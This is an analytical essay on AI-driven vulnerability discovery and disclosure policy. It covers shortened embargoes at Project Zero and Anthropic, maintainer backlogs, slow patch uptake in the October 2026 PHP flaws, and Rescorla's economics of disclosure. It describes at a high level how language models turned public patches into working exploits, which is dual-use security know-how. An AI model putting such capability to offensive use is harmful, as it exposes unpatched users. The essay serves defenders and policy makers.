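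Anand tells the story because it is striking, so it is no guide to the average flaw, but there are signs of the same thing on a larger scale. Google reported in *Expanding Transparency* that its bug reward program received 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023. It gave no total, so some of the increase may reflect a larger number of reports. Lbath and colleagues note that in October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on, within six weeks, and attackers tried to exploit it before the embargo ended. Linux's maintainers now ask people to treat any bug found with a language model as already public, which amounts to rejecting the embargo for those bugs. Lbath and colleagues, however, still cite RAND's 2017 figure for how often others rediscover a privately held flaw.

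An embargo on a Linux flaw called Dirty Frag lasted only hours. The researcher Hyunwoo Kim and the makers of Linux distributions (packaged versions of the system) had agreed to keep it secret for five days so that the distributions could prepare their patches together. An outside party published details the same day, before any distribution had a patch ready, and within 24 hours Microsoft's security team confirmed that attackers were using the flaw. The Decoder describes the outsiders as independent finders, but by Anand's account Kim had already submitted patches in public, so somebody may have worked backwards from those. If so, Dirty Frag is an example of how much a patch can reveal about a flaw, and is weaker evidence that separate researchers find the same flaws.

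Anand used a language model to turn several published security patches for React, a popular toolkit for building websites, into a working exploit. This took 30 minutes, while experienced specialists used to need days. He ran the exploit on his own machine against a test program, and it could only take a service offline, which is far less than an intruder would want. Lbath and colleagues describe stronger demonstrations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview used public patches to write exploits within hours for the software at the core of web browsers. GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, developed attacks against six releases of Firefox using only information that was public when each came out.

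### What attackers have done so far

Lbath and colleagues found no marked shortening by 2026 in the delay between a flaw's CVE entry and its listing in the catalogue of exploited flaws kept by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. CISA lists a flaw once it has reliable evidence of an attack, so the delay should have shrunk in 2026 if attackers worked as fast as these demonstrations. Among flaws listed within 90 days of their CVE entry, the median delay was between 2 and 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026. Public exploit code appeared slightly later in 2026, at a median of 5 days after the entry, against 1 to 2 days from 2020 to 2025.

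Each year, between 24% and 30% of the flaws added to the catalogue were listed on or before the day of their CVE entry. This share is the most useful number for judging embargoes, because attackers must have known of those flaws before the public did. It should have risen if language models were helping attackers find flaws during the embargo, but it did not.

This evidence has several limitations. The 2026 figures cover entries only up to mid-July, before the PHP case. CISA can list only the attacks that somebody detects. A median of a few days also has little room to fall. The measure tracks the speed of attacks, not their number. More than twice as many flaws became public in 2026 as in 2025, so attackers could be exploiting many more of them at the same pace.

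The security company Mandiant, whose figures Lbath and colleagues also cite, reports a very different trend. The first observed attack came an average of 63 days after the patch in 2018 and 2019, but only 5 days after it in 2023. For 2025, Mandiant estimates that the first attack came 7 days before the patch on average. Both results can be right, because a mean is much more sensitive than a median to a few flaws that attackers used long before anyone patched them. Most of the decline Mandiant reports came before language models could find flaws in real software, so something else must have caused it.

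Lbath and colleagues offer two possible explanations for their result. Defenders may have absorbed a larger number of serious flaws without slowing down, or attackers may not yet use these models at scale, or not in ways that the catalogues record. They say they cannot tell from the records which explanation is right. Attackers have started trying to use the models. Infosecurity Magazine reported that in November Google's threat researchers found an exposed server holding tools that an attacker had built to look for vulnerabilities and turn them into weapons. But Lbath and colleagues found no source that attributes a measurable share of break-ins to language models.

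### Project Zero and Anthropic shorten their deadlines

Project Zero announced a new policy called Full X on 13 November 2026. The team publishes the details of a flaw X days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor has fixed it. X is 90 for now, and will fall to 60 on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028. The policy removes the extra month after a patch. It also removes the two-week grace period, so if a vendor patches a flaw on day 95, the details will appear before the patch.

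Natalie Silvanovich of Project Zero gave three reasons, all related to language models. Several parties, some of them hostile, are now more likely to find the same flaw during an embargo. Attackers can also work out a flaw from its patch almost at once, so holding back the details for another month protects nobody and may give users "a false sense of secrecy", as Help Net Security paraphrased the team's argument. Finally, the team now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, so it can no longer negotiate with vendors over whether each one counts as fixed. It will still track fixes, but they will not affect the disclosure date.

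Some exceptions remain. A separate Google policy covers flaws that attackers are already using. Project Zero may publish a flaw early if someone else already has or if the vendor asks. Hardware flaws may still get more time, as Spectre and Meltdown did.

Anthropic followed on 16 November. From 1 January 2027, it will give vendors 30 days to fix the critical and high-severity flaws it reports and 45 days to fix the rest, down from 90. Its reasoning was close to Project Zero's. According to a post quoted in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines as researchers tighten bug disclosure windows*, the old deadlines assumed that people write fixes at human speed and that rediscovery is unlikely, but "neither assumption holds today." Models can now help write fixes, and when one model can find a flaw, another increasingly can too.

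The two policies differ on how much a patch reveals to attackers. Anthropic will still wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, down from 45. Project Zero considers that wait pointless, and Anand's 30-minute result supports its view for skilled attackers. The argument for waiting is that full details also help people who could not have worked them out from the patch, even with a model, but nobody has measured how many such people are left.

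They also disagree about severity. Project Zero won't use it to set dates, because it thinks severity affects how much harm an attacker can do with a flaw but not how likely the attacker is to find it. The little evidence there is suggests that less severe flaws are easier to find. Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug reward programs, told Herr and colleagues that 16.9% of its most severe flaws had a second finder, against 28.1% and 25.8% in the next two grades. Anthropic chose a shorter embargo for more severe flaws, which is the opposite of what these figures alone would support. But expected damage depends on both likelihood and harm, and a critical flaw can easily be harmful enough to deserve the shorter embargo.

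Anthropic's rules are more flexible. It will agree on a separate timetable for software that is hard to update, such as the systems that run critical infrastructure, and for flaws that can only be fixed by changing a technical standard. It will also send a patch or workaround with its reports where it can. At the same time, according to Infosecurity Magazine, it gave maintainers another 30 days on serious flaws that had already passed the 90-day deadline. Evidently some maintainers were missing that deadline when Anthropic decided to cut it to 30 days.

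### Objections to 30 days

Project Zero consulted the vendors to whom it reports the most flaws about an immediate switch to shorter deadlines. They mainly worried that attackers would learn of unfixed flaws while vendors were still learning to work faster. They also warned that a harsh deadline would make them fix flaws reported by Project Zero before more dangerous ones reported by others, and that vendors who could not possibly meet it might stop trying. Project Zero therefore phased in the shorter deadlines over more than a year. Ivan Milenkovic of the security company Qualys told Infosecurity Magazine that the vendors' objection was fair, "but the alternative was letting attackers set the deadline."

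Milenkovic's reply is strong if attackers already have the flaw by day 30, but the formula suggests that for most flaws they would not. Even at the assumed rediscovery rate of 90% a year, there is an 83% chance that nobody else has found a given flaw by then, and publishing it unfixed tells everyone about it. People would have to find the same flaw independently about eight times a year for a second finder to be more likely than not within 30 days. Anand's flaw was found at a far higher rate than that, and flaws that any good model finds on a first scan may be too. Other flaws would probably still be secret on day 30, so publishing them then is justified only if the threat of publication makes vendors finish their fixes sooner.

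Vendors may not be able to finish that soon. Chrome's team is fast by industry standards, but Lbath and colleagues found that its median time to fix a flaw reported from outside was still 36 to 45 days in 2026. The median was 16 to 26 days for reports that named an AI system as the finder. The typical fix in the Zero Day Initiative's program takes more than three months. Some of that time is probably spent waiting, which a tighter deadline would eliminate. The rest is needed for the work, and cutting that time short only exposes users, as the 30-day deadline did in the invented example.

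The security researcher Marcus Hutchins objected on behalf of the people who do that work, predicting that "eventually, the software maintainers are just going to burn out and give up." Many widely used open-source programs depend on volunteers, who can't add staff when reports pile up. According to ITPro, Silvanovich replied on X that volunteer projects had fixed every flaw Project Zero sent them in 2026 in under 30 days, except one that took 31. This suggests that 30 days is enough for a volunteer who receives a clear report about a serious flaw. But the record covers only one well-known team, which checks its findings carefully before sending them. Hutchins was worried about maintainers' whole workload, which now includes reports from other people using language models.

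## Whether fixing keeps up with finding, and whether fixes reach users

Hutchins's prediction that maintainers will burn out is about a queue of reports. Each report protects users only after someone has checked it and written, tested and released a fix, and the users have installed that fix.

### Fifty reports and time for forty

Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, models an organization's unfixed flaws as a backlog:

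monthly change in the backlog = a − r

Here *a* is the number of valid reports that arrive in a month, and *r* is the number the organization fixes that month, which can't exceed its capacity, μ (mu). The backlog stays under control only if the long-run average of *a* is below μ.

Suppose a project receives 50 valid reports a month and can fix 40, so its backlog grows by 10 a month. If the team takes reports in order, a new report waits 30 days for its turn after four months, when 40 are waiting, and 90 days after a year, when 120 are waiting. The team can then no longer meet a 30-day deadline after four months, or a 90-day deadline after a year, even though it fixes four reports for every five it receives. If reports then fall to 30 a month, the team needs another year to clear the backlog.

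A project can fall behind even when it receives fewer valid reports than it can fix, because the same people also have to reject the invalid ones. Suppose a team has time for 40 fixes a month and receives 30 valid reports and 60 invalid ones. If rejecting an invalid report takes a quarter as long as fixing a valid one, the invalid reports take as much time as 15 fixes, and the team has 45 fixes' worth of work. Faghani's capacity term doesn't include this time, though he assumes that an overloaded team gets worse at picking out the dangerous reports.

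The proportions in this example are plausible. According to @IT's *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない？* (2026), PHP's security team has published 15 CVE entries since July 2026, and in the same period dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. Lbath and colleagues found that the share of genuine reports ranged from about 5% at curl, a widely used data transfer tool, in 2025 to 97% at the encryption library wolfSSL. By October 2026, curl's maintainer was describing a high volume of good reports, which saves him time on checking but gives him more to fix.

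Faghani also models the supply of flaws still to be found. Programmers keep adding new ones, and a faster search uses up the old ones sooner. In the long run, a project can't receive reports of new flaws faster than its programmers create them, however good the search is. In this model, AI produces a surge of reports, and the backlog shrinks afterwards only if maintainers can fix flaws faster than programmers introduce them.

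Faghani then simulated a network of 260 connected systems in which AI increased the rate of discovery up to tenfold. The parameters are assumptions, so the results show what follows from the model and are not a forecast. They also seem to conflict with the claim in his abstract that, in networks dominated by a few hubs, dividing up the network can limit the spread of an attack better than faster fixing. In his table for such a network, doubling the capacity to fix flaws lowered his measure of risk to 0.66, while weakening the connections between systems by 60% lowered it only to 0.83. Doing both lowered it to 0.62.

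### How many reports end in a fix

The best evidence on real queues is a table that Lbath and colleagues compiled from the records of programs that find flaws and report them to the code's owners. They group the programs by how the reports arrive. OSS-Fuzz and syzbot are older automatic systems that feed software malformed input until something breaks. Open-source projects build OSS-Fuzz into their workflow, while syzbot sends its results to Linux developers. FuzzingBrain and Google's Big Sleep are AI systems that send a few selected reports. XBOW, a company with an AI agent for finding flaws, submitted its reports through HackerOne, a platform for bug reward programs. In Patch the Planet, an OpenAI initiative run with the security company Trail of Bits, engineers review what the models find before maintainers see it.

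| Program | How reports arrive | Period | Reports | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz | Owner's workflow | Within 90 days | 23,907 | 71% |
| Big Sleep | Selected | To October 2026 | 87 | 94% |
| FuzzingBrain | Selected | To February 2026 | 62 | 58% |
| syzbot | In bulk | Within 90 days | 8,387 | 26% |
| Anthropic, checked by an outside firm | In bulk | To November 2026 | 1,871 | 25% |
| Patch the Planet | In bulk | To November 2026 | 2,118 | 24% |
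| XBOW | In bulk | To June 2025 | 1,060 | 12% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | In bulk | To November 2026 | 3,216 | 5% |

Lbath and colleagues warn that the programs differ in their targets and in the validity, severity and age of their reports, so the way a report arrives can't explain the whole gap. The figures also cover different periods. Those for OSS-Fuzz and syzbot count fixes made within 90 days of each report, but the others count all fixes made by a certain date, including for reports only a few weeks old. A program that is growing quickly will therefore look worse than one that has stopped. XBOW's 12% is low partly because the companies that received its reports rejected 28% of those they had closed.

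Bad reports probably do not explain why so few of Anthropic's checked reports were fixed, since outside firms confirmed 90.6% of the 1,752 Claude Mythos Preview findings they assessed. Fixes were also slow before language models existed. Linux's developers fixed only 26% of the reports from the older Syzbot system within 90 days, although some of the unfixed bugs may have been minor.

These figures are compatible with the steady repair times in the Zero Day Initiative's advisories, because the median repair time includes only fixed flaws. If maintainers promptly fixed the reported flaws they considered important and ignored the rest, the median would stay the same while their backlog grew.

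Volunteer projects took 30 days or less to fix nearly every vulnerability that Project Zero reported in 2026, which is the clearest evidence against the idea that maintainers cannot keep up. Big Sleep's reports have a similar fix rate. But both send few reports, so neither record shows how maintainers would cope if everyone with a capable model sent them reports as good as these.

Sending a patch with the report should shorten the queue, since the maintainer then has to review a fix instead of writing one. Maintainers merged 69% of the patches that OpenAI's Patch the Planet submitted, but they had fixed only 24% of the flaws it reported. *Patch the Planet* (2026) acknowledges that many maintainers already have to sort through more reports "with the same limited time and resources". Patches also need careful review, since about 7% of the 4,080 security fixes that Frank Li and Vern Paxson studied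 in 2017 did not fully remove the flaw.

### From a released patch to an installed one

In *The Attack of the Clones* (2015), Antonio Nappa and colleagues tracked the patching of 1,593 vulnerabilities in ten common desktop programs on 8.4 million computers over five years. For the median flaw, at most 14% of the vulnerable computers had the patch when an exploit appeared. Most users were therefore still exposed when attacks became easy, even though the vendor had often released a fix.

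Lbath and colleagues report that silent updates reached half of the vulnerable machines in 27 days, compared with 41 days for manual updates. Companies can be slower still, because they test patches before installing them. Kotzias and colleagues found in 2019 that a patch for desktop software could take more than six months to reach 90% of a company's machines. Verizon reported that organizations had fully dealt with only 26% of even the flaws that attackers are known to be using in 2025.

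One possible reason is that owners do not know they are exposed. Zakir Durumeric and colleagues tested this in *The Matter of Heartbleed* (2014). Three weeks after Heartbleed became public, they began notifying the operators of about 150,000 machines that were still vulnerable, contacting one group first and using the other as a comparison. Over the next eight days, about 40% of the notified group patched, compared with about 27% of the group not yet notified. Notification therefore raised the patching rate by nearly half, a large effect for a single message. But most of the notified group still had not patched, even after three weeks of worldwide news coverage and a direct warning.

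### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The flaw in PHP that several parties found at about the same time had been partly known for two years. According to @IT, whose account is based largely on that of the PHP Foundation, which supports the language, a developer fixing problems found by an outside security audit in 2024 noticed signs of a problem in how PHP behaves when it runs out of memory. Nobody had a working attack, so other fixes came first. The possible repairs also could have broken existing programs, and the security team wanted consensus but could not agree on a repair.

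On 11 August 2026 the security company Calif reported that attackers could use the problem to run their own code on a server, and OpenAI independently identified the same cause that day. The security company Wiz reported another way to attack on 24 August, and OpenAI reported one more on 18 September. Fixing the problem was now the top priority, but the patch came out only on 21 October, 71 days after Calif's report. The foundation has called the delay a structural failure of decision-making and resources, and plans to let the team decide by majority vote. Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* (2026) reported that the foundation has one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors. More staff would have helped, but in 2024 the team knew of the problem and could not agree on a fix. A queue model in which every report takes the same amount of work leaves out this kind of delay.

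The embargo broke down in its last days. TechRadar's *What is PHP2Shell and what does it mean for you* (2026) reports that Amazon's threat researchers saw an attempt to exploit the flaws on 17 October and could not tell how the attacker had learned of them. Elizabeth Barron, the foundation's director, said that nobody had reported exploitation before the fix. Both statements may be true if the attempt failed. On 20 October the CVE numbers spread on social media, and the team moved the release forward by a day. Fastly's *PHP2Shell* (2026) describes what happened next. Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack that evening, and the first scanning tool named after the flaws appeared in Fastly's records about eight hours later. The security company Chainguard, which had received the fix early, then released software containing it more than six hours before the official patch, giving attackers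 code they could study to work out the flaws.

Users were slow to install the patch, as Nappa's results would suggest. On 23 October, two days after its release, Censys, a company that scans the internet, counted more than 34.4 million PHP installations that were still vulnerable, according to Root.cz's *Miliony pokusů o zneužití chyby PHP2Shell, úspěšné napadení zatím nikdo nepotvrdil* (2026). Four weeks after the release, more than half of the 50 million servers originally exposed had still not installed the patch, according to Cybernews' *PHP won’t let admins catch a break* (2026), which also used Censys data. Nearly 73% of PHP installations were running versions that the PHP project no longer supports. The project took the unusual step of publishing repaired source code for three of these versions, but their users had to build the software themselves or wait for a hosting company or distributor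 to do it.

Counts of vulnerable servers are rough. Christiaan Beek of the security company Rapid7 told ITPro (*The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*, 2026) that version numbers were unreliable and that outside scans produced both overcounts and undercounts. Many distributors add a security fix to an old version without changing its number, so a scan counts a repaired server as vulnerable. Other servers do not reveal their version.

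### Was the threat overblown?

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organizations that could not patch to take their systems offline. London's Metropolitan Police and some Dutch government services took down websites, and Australia's signals intelligence agency took down the site that carried its advice on the flaws.

About three weeks after the patch, Daniel Card, a security consultant, told ITPro that he had seen no sign of mass exploitation. Companies had recorded millions of attack attempts but only a handful of confirmed break-ins, mostly on firewalls whose administration pages were open to the internet. Howard Hughes of the security company LRQA said this was because an attacker needs to know how the particular server's memory is arranged, which is hard to learn from outside without crashing the program. On the day of the release, the developer Elias Taylor had said that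 many of the exploits people were posting did not work on an ordinary installation, according to TecnoAndroid's *PHP2Shell* (2026). The number of attempts was also a poor guide to danger, because about a third of the traffic that Fastly recorded from tools named after the flaws was labelled by its senders as defensive checking.

Other evidence shows that the attacks were real. Wiz and the monitoring company Datadog demonstrated ways to take over a server whose own application had no flaw. Root.cz's *PHP2Shell je nyní úspěšně zneužíván v reálném prostředí* (2026) reports that the researcher Adel Karimi then recorded a successful attack on one of his decoy servers, and that Hutchins confirmed it. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes attacks from 30 October on Check Point security products, in which intruders installed backdoors and destructive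 tools. Cybernews reports that hackers with suspected links to China used the flaws to enter a network affiliated with the US government, and that the security company Dream found dozens of compromised firewalls.

The critics were right that attackers had not taken over PHP servers in large numbers by mid-November, but by then many organizations had patched in a hurry or gone offline. Nobody can say how much worse the harm would have been otherwise. Card cautioned that earlier break-ins might still come to light. Hughes recommended treating any server exposed before its patch as possibly compromised, because an attacker could have stolen passwords from memory without taking control of the machine.

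### Patches that break things

Owners have a good reason to delay installing a patch, because it may stop their systems working. In the week before 18 November, Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration, JPMorgan Chase, the National Security Agency and Apple all had outages. Citing press coverage, Hendrix and Faler wrote in *Bugmageddon?* (2026) that the outages suggested the rush to patch was breaking things. They inferred this from the timing. Their account does not link any of the five outages to a particular patch, and large organizations have outages for many other reasons.

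The volume of patches makes the explanation plausible. Hendrix and Faler note that Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in one monthly release in July, and that Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to patch flaws found by Claude Mythos Preview. Even a very reliable process produces some bad fixes at this scale. OpenAI's Defense Factory, which writes and checks patches for the company's partners, had to withdraw 0.53% of its fixes. At that rate, a batch of 622 would contain about three bad ones, though most would probably cause something much less serious than an outage. Automatic updates to a program's components fail more often. Alfadel and colleagues found in 2021 that 3% of the security updates they studied stopped the program from compiling.

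Operators who test each patch for a month avoid most of these failures but give attackers a month to use the flaw. That was often a reasonable trade when attackers needed weeks to write an exploit, but it is a much worse one if they need hours. An organization facing several times as many patches also has less time to test each one.

### OpenAI's five-stage plan

The day after the PHP patch, OpenAI proposed a procedure for critical flaws in software that many products share, based on its part in the PHP response. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes five stages:

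1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw, write a fix and test it. They also use leading AI models to look for ways around the fix and for similar flaws.
2. Some affected organizations get a head start. A distributor might adapt the fix to an older version, and a security company might write rules that block malicious traffic.
3. The group informs governments. For PHP these included the White House and CISA.
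4. Once the fix and the publication plan are settled, maintainers tell more distributors, service providers and operators.
5. After the patch is out, the group publishes guidance and keeps helping operators install it.

The maintainers decide who hears about a flaw early. OpenAI suggests they consider how many others an organization protects, how long it needs to prepare, and whether it can keep a secret. Each recipient would get only the information its job requires. Some might get signs of an attack to look for in their logs, while others might get a working exploit. The group would reconsider the timetable if the flaw leaked, if attackers began to use it, or if stalled repairs were raising the risk to users.

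The plan addresses the slow spread of patches by letting organizations that serve many users prepare before attackers can study the fix. But this requires telling more people, and the PHP embargo failed because of people who had been told. Chainguard had the fix early and released it by mistake, and advice given to a few infrastructure providers may also have leaked. OpenAI has asked maintainers and operators how to weigh wide early notice against the risk of leaks. The plan also doesn't directly address the shortage of maintainers. Even with help from OpenAI and several security companies, PHP needed ten weeks, and few projects could expect that much help for every serious flaw.

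OpenAI has also asked how to repair old versions that no longer receive updates, and whether governments or operators should be able to use a flaw to patch machines they own or manage but have lost administrative access to. In the longer term, it imagines a system that continuously scans the whole internet and either alerts the owners of vulnerable sites or patches the sites itself. The Heartbleed experiment suggests that alerts would help but would leave many machines unpatched. Automatic patching would reach more of them but could break systems whose owners had no chance to test the patch. Either approach would need a better test for vulnerability than the version numbers that misled people in October.

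## Whether finding and fixing flaws leaves software safer

Repairing flaws like PHP's takes maintainers and server owners a lot of work. That work makes software safer if so few flaws remain that each fix leaves attackers noticeably less to find, or if attackers would have found the same flaw anyway. If neither is true, releasing a fix can do harm, because it shows attackers a flaw they would have missed, before most machines are patched.

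### Rescorla's case against looking for flaws

The security engineer Eric Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, a 2004 workshop paper that a journal published in 2005, turned this worry into a calculation. He imagined someone who is the first to discover a flaw in a widely used program. If the finder tells the vendor, the vendor releases a patch, and attackers who read the announcement break into machines that nobody has patched yet. Call the damage from these attacks C_public. If the finder keeps quiet, there may be no damage at all. But with some probability *p*, attackers will find the flaw themselves. They will exploit it in secret, doing damage C_private, until somebody notices. The flaw then becomes public and the public attacks follow as before. Telling the vendor lowers the expected damage only if

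p × (C_private + C_public) > C_public

If secret attacks do a tenth as much damage as public ones, finding and fixing a flaw reduces total damage only if *p*, the chance that someone else would have rediscovered it, is above 91%. If they do equal damage, *p* has to be above 50%. At the 2017 rediscovery rate of 12.7% a year, *p* would reach 50% after about five years and 91% after almost 18.

Rescorla chose assumptions that favored disclosure. He assumed that any second finder would be hostile and that patches never introduce new flaws. But he left out Schneier's argument that embarrassment pushes vendors to write safer software, because he knew of no good data on it. The later estimates by Arora and colleagues do not fill that gap, since they measure how soon vendors patch a known flaw, not how many flaws the next release contains.

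To estimate *p*, Rescorla needed to know whether flaws run out, in which case people should find fewer in a given release as it ages. He used data from ICAT, a US government database that later became the National Vulnerability Database, to follow four releases: Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. None showed a statistically significant decline. He then grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, from 1997 to 2000, and found a clear decline only for 1999.

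When Rescorla pooled all 1,391 usable flaws, the rate of discovery did fall as programs aged. Part of the fall was an artifact, because a program released in 2000 could not yet have had any five-year-old flaws when he collected the data. Even so, the fall was slow. He gives the flaws' half-life as about 2.5 years in one place and 3.5 in another, and the curve he fitted implies 2.8.

Rescorla concluded that if flaws do not run out at all, *p* is close to zero and nearly every disclosure adds to the damage. If they run out slowly, he argued, attackers will find each flaw eventually, so the choice is between taking the damage now and taking it later. Economists usually discount later damage by 3% to 12% a year. At 3%, disclosure is worthwhile only if a hostile discovery does at least 12% more damage than a friendly one, and at 12%, it must do at least 52% more. Rescorla doubted that the difference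 was that large. He cited a claim that secret flaws leak within about a month, and he expected most of the damage to come after publication because owners patch so slowly.

Bilge and Dumitraș's later study of zero-days gave Rescorla's argument mixed support. Attackers had kept flaws secret for far longer than a month, but most attacks came after disclosure, as he expected. The study does not settle whether attacks do more damage before or after disclosure because, as he acknowledged, attackers tend to use secret flaws on valuable targets.

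His calculation also depends on how software reaches its users. He noted that automatic patching would reduce C_public and make disclosure look better, and that the calculation would differ for a vendor that could fix flaws without revealing them. Automatic updates have spread since 2004, but attackers have also become much faster at working out a flaw from its patch.

Some of Rescorla's readers objected at once. On a mailing list for cryptographers, Thor Lancelot Simon wrote that, in his long experience, different people tend to find the same bugs, which would make *p* much larger. Rescorla replied that the question was open and had not been studied enough. Another reader, Ariel Waissbein, argued that Rescorla had overlooked what the security community learns from its mistakes, which can lead to general solutions. Rescorla had criticized only the routine publication of more flaws of known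 kinds, and his paper excluded research into new kinds.

In the Bugtraq post *Paper announcement*, Whelan (2004) compared Rescorla to a man who bails out a leaking ship, sees that the water has not gone down and decides to trim the sails instead. The comparison works for a program that keeps receiving new code. It works less well for the releases that Rescorla followed, because he assumed that nobody was adding new flaws to them, so fixing flaws should leave fewer to find.

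### OpenBSD's flaws from 1998 to 2005

In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter looked for the decline that Rescorla had failed to find. They chose OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first, reasoning that if flaws did not run out there, they probably would not run out anywhere. OpenBSD also keeps a public record of every change to its code. Ozment and Schechter examined the old code by hand to find when each flaw had entered the system, whereas Rescorla had relied on a database's list of affected versions.

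They started with version 2.3, released in May 1998. Over the next seven and a half years and fourteen further versions, people reported 140 flaws, of which 87 had been present in version 2.3. Ozment and Schechter call these 87 flaws foundational. They matter because later versions could not add to them, so the number remaining could only fall.

People reported 58 foundational flaws in the first half of the period and 28 in the second. In the statistical model that best fitted the data, the rate fell from one report every 20 days to one every 42. Under the same model, people had found an estimated 67.6% of the foundational flaws by the end of the period, which would leave about 42 undiscovered. But the decline was slow. It took at least 2.6 years to find half of the flaws, and the trend became statistically significant only after six years.

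Reports may have fallen because interest in the old code faded, even if plenty of flaws remained. Ozment and Schechter could not measure how many people were looking for flaws, how skilled they were or how long they spent. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, give some reason to take this explanation seriously. They found that at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, the number of people fixing vulnerabilities rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. Changes in the number of people could have caused the changes in fixes, or Mozilla could have needed fewer people when there were fewer flaws to fix.

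Ozment and Schechter thought their results might differ from Rescorla's because of limitations in his data. ICAT's records sometimes omitted old versions that contained a flaw, which made the flaw look newer than it was. But Rescorla had already pointed out that this error exaggerates any decline, so correcting it should have strengthened his conclusion. The results may differ instead because OpenBSD is unusual. Its developers audited the whole system before version 2.3, and few projects have worked as hard at removing old flaws.

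Even if OpenBSD is typical, its record does not refute Rescorla. Half of its foundational flaws took at least 2.6 years to surface, about as long as the half-life in the case most favorable to disclosure, where he still concluded that disclosure was not worthwhile. Ozment and Schechter showed that flaws can run out, but they did not estimate how much damage attackers do with a secret flaw compared with a public one, and Rescorla's result depends on that ratio.

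### Why more searching helps attackers first

Rescorla treats the search for flaws as something defenders choose to do while attackers carry on as before, but better tools usually reach both sides. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. In its model of software vulnerabilities, growing investment favors attackers at low levels and defenders at high levels.

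As an illustration, suppose a program has 100 flaws, attackers and defenders search independently, and each side has the same chance of finding any given flaw. Defenders fix the flaws they find, so attackers can use only those they find and defenders miss.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Flaws only attackers know | Chance that attackers have at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 63% |
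| 10% | 9 | over 99% |
| 50% | 25 | over 99% |
| 90% | 9 | over 99% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

When both sides search only a little, they rarely find the same flaws, so better tools mostly give attackers flaws that defenders haven't fixed. Once both search thoroughly, defenders have already fixed nearly everything that attackers find. In this example, better tools start to favor defenders when each side finds half of the flaws.

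An attacker who needs only one way in benefits for much longer. Defenders can find 90% of the flaws and still almost certainly leave one that attackers know about. Ross Anderson, whose work Rescorla cites, had similarly argued that a large number of hard-to-find flaws favors the attacker, because finding one is easier than finding them all.

The table leaves out the new flaws that programmers add all the time. Of the 140 flaws in OpenBSD, 53 came in with later versions. New code was not reliably safer than old code. By the end of the study, people had reported 8.6 flaws per million lines in version 2.3, 33 per million in the code that came with version 2.4, and none in the code from version 2.8. Some of the flaws in version 2.4 were in OpenSSL and in software for managing encryption keys, which the developers had added to make the system more secure.

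Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD record to 2020 and added Firefox from 2011. Flaws per line of code generally fell from one release to the next in both programs, but flaws per line of new code fluctuated without a clear trend. Both programs became safer because people kept removing old flaws, not because programmers had learned to avoid creating new ones. The latest releases probably look better than they are, because flaws often take years to surface.

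If new flaws keep arriving, defenders never finish. If each release adds 10 flaws and defenders find and fix 90% of all the flaws present before the next release, about one flaw survives each time. If they find and fix only half, the number left settles at about 10. A better search keeps that number lower for as long as defenders keep it up. Attackers can examine the new code with the same tools, so each release also starts a new race to find its flaws.

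### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a better tool for finding flaws in their own software and in open-source code. Anthropic withheld the model from nearly everyone else. The twelve launch partners were Anthropic itself, Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon's cloud business, the chipmakers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the network equipment maker Cisco, the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 organizations that it did not name. IBM announced in May that it had joined, and on 2 June the program expanded by about 150 organizations.

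In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), the economist Thomas Mosk used the program to measure the effects of access to such a model. Mythos Preview was well ahead of its rivals at the time. It scored 57.2 on a US government test of writing working exploits, against 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 21.4 for GLM-5.2, one of the strongest Chinese models.

Mosk compared the twelve launch partners and IBM with 267 Chinese firms. Anthropic had barred Chinese-controlled firms from all of its models since September 2025, so none of them could join at any point. He counted the flaws made public in each group each month from October 2025 to September 2026, then estimated how much faster the count had grown at the Glasswing firms after they got access. A general rise in bug hunting that affected both groups equally would not change this estimate.

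### More disclosures, with no slowdown in fixes

Disclosures by Glasswing firms rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms. Each Glasswing firm had previously disclosed about 29 flaws a month, and the increase added about 36 more. Disclosures of the flaws that could do the most damage went up about two and a half times. AI systems find memory errors easily because a crash confirms them, but disclosures of flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks, rose about as much.

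The firms also seem to have found new flaws rather than published a backlog of old ones. The median time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the entry fell from 75 days to 22, whereas a backlog would have shown long delays. The number of flaws found by a firm's own staff rose from about 4 a month to 32.

The size of the effect depends on the comparison. The increase was about 90% against only the 27 Chinese technology companies that Mosk identified by name. It was about 40% against 26 large firms outside China, and by one of his two tests that increase could be due to chance. He had to end that comparison in May because some of those firms may have gained access in the June expansion, so it misses the months in which Glasswing disclosures rose most. A method that uses raw counts gives an increase of about 210% over the Chinese firms. All of these estimates are increases, and 120%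 is somewhere in the middle.

Mosk found no sign that fixes slowed down. Compared with other vendors, Glasswing vendors did not become slower to fix flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative, and his estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions, whose security teams had no access to the model, still shipped fixes for Glasswing firms' flaws with a median delay of one day.

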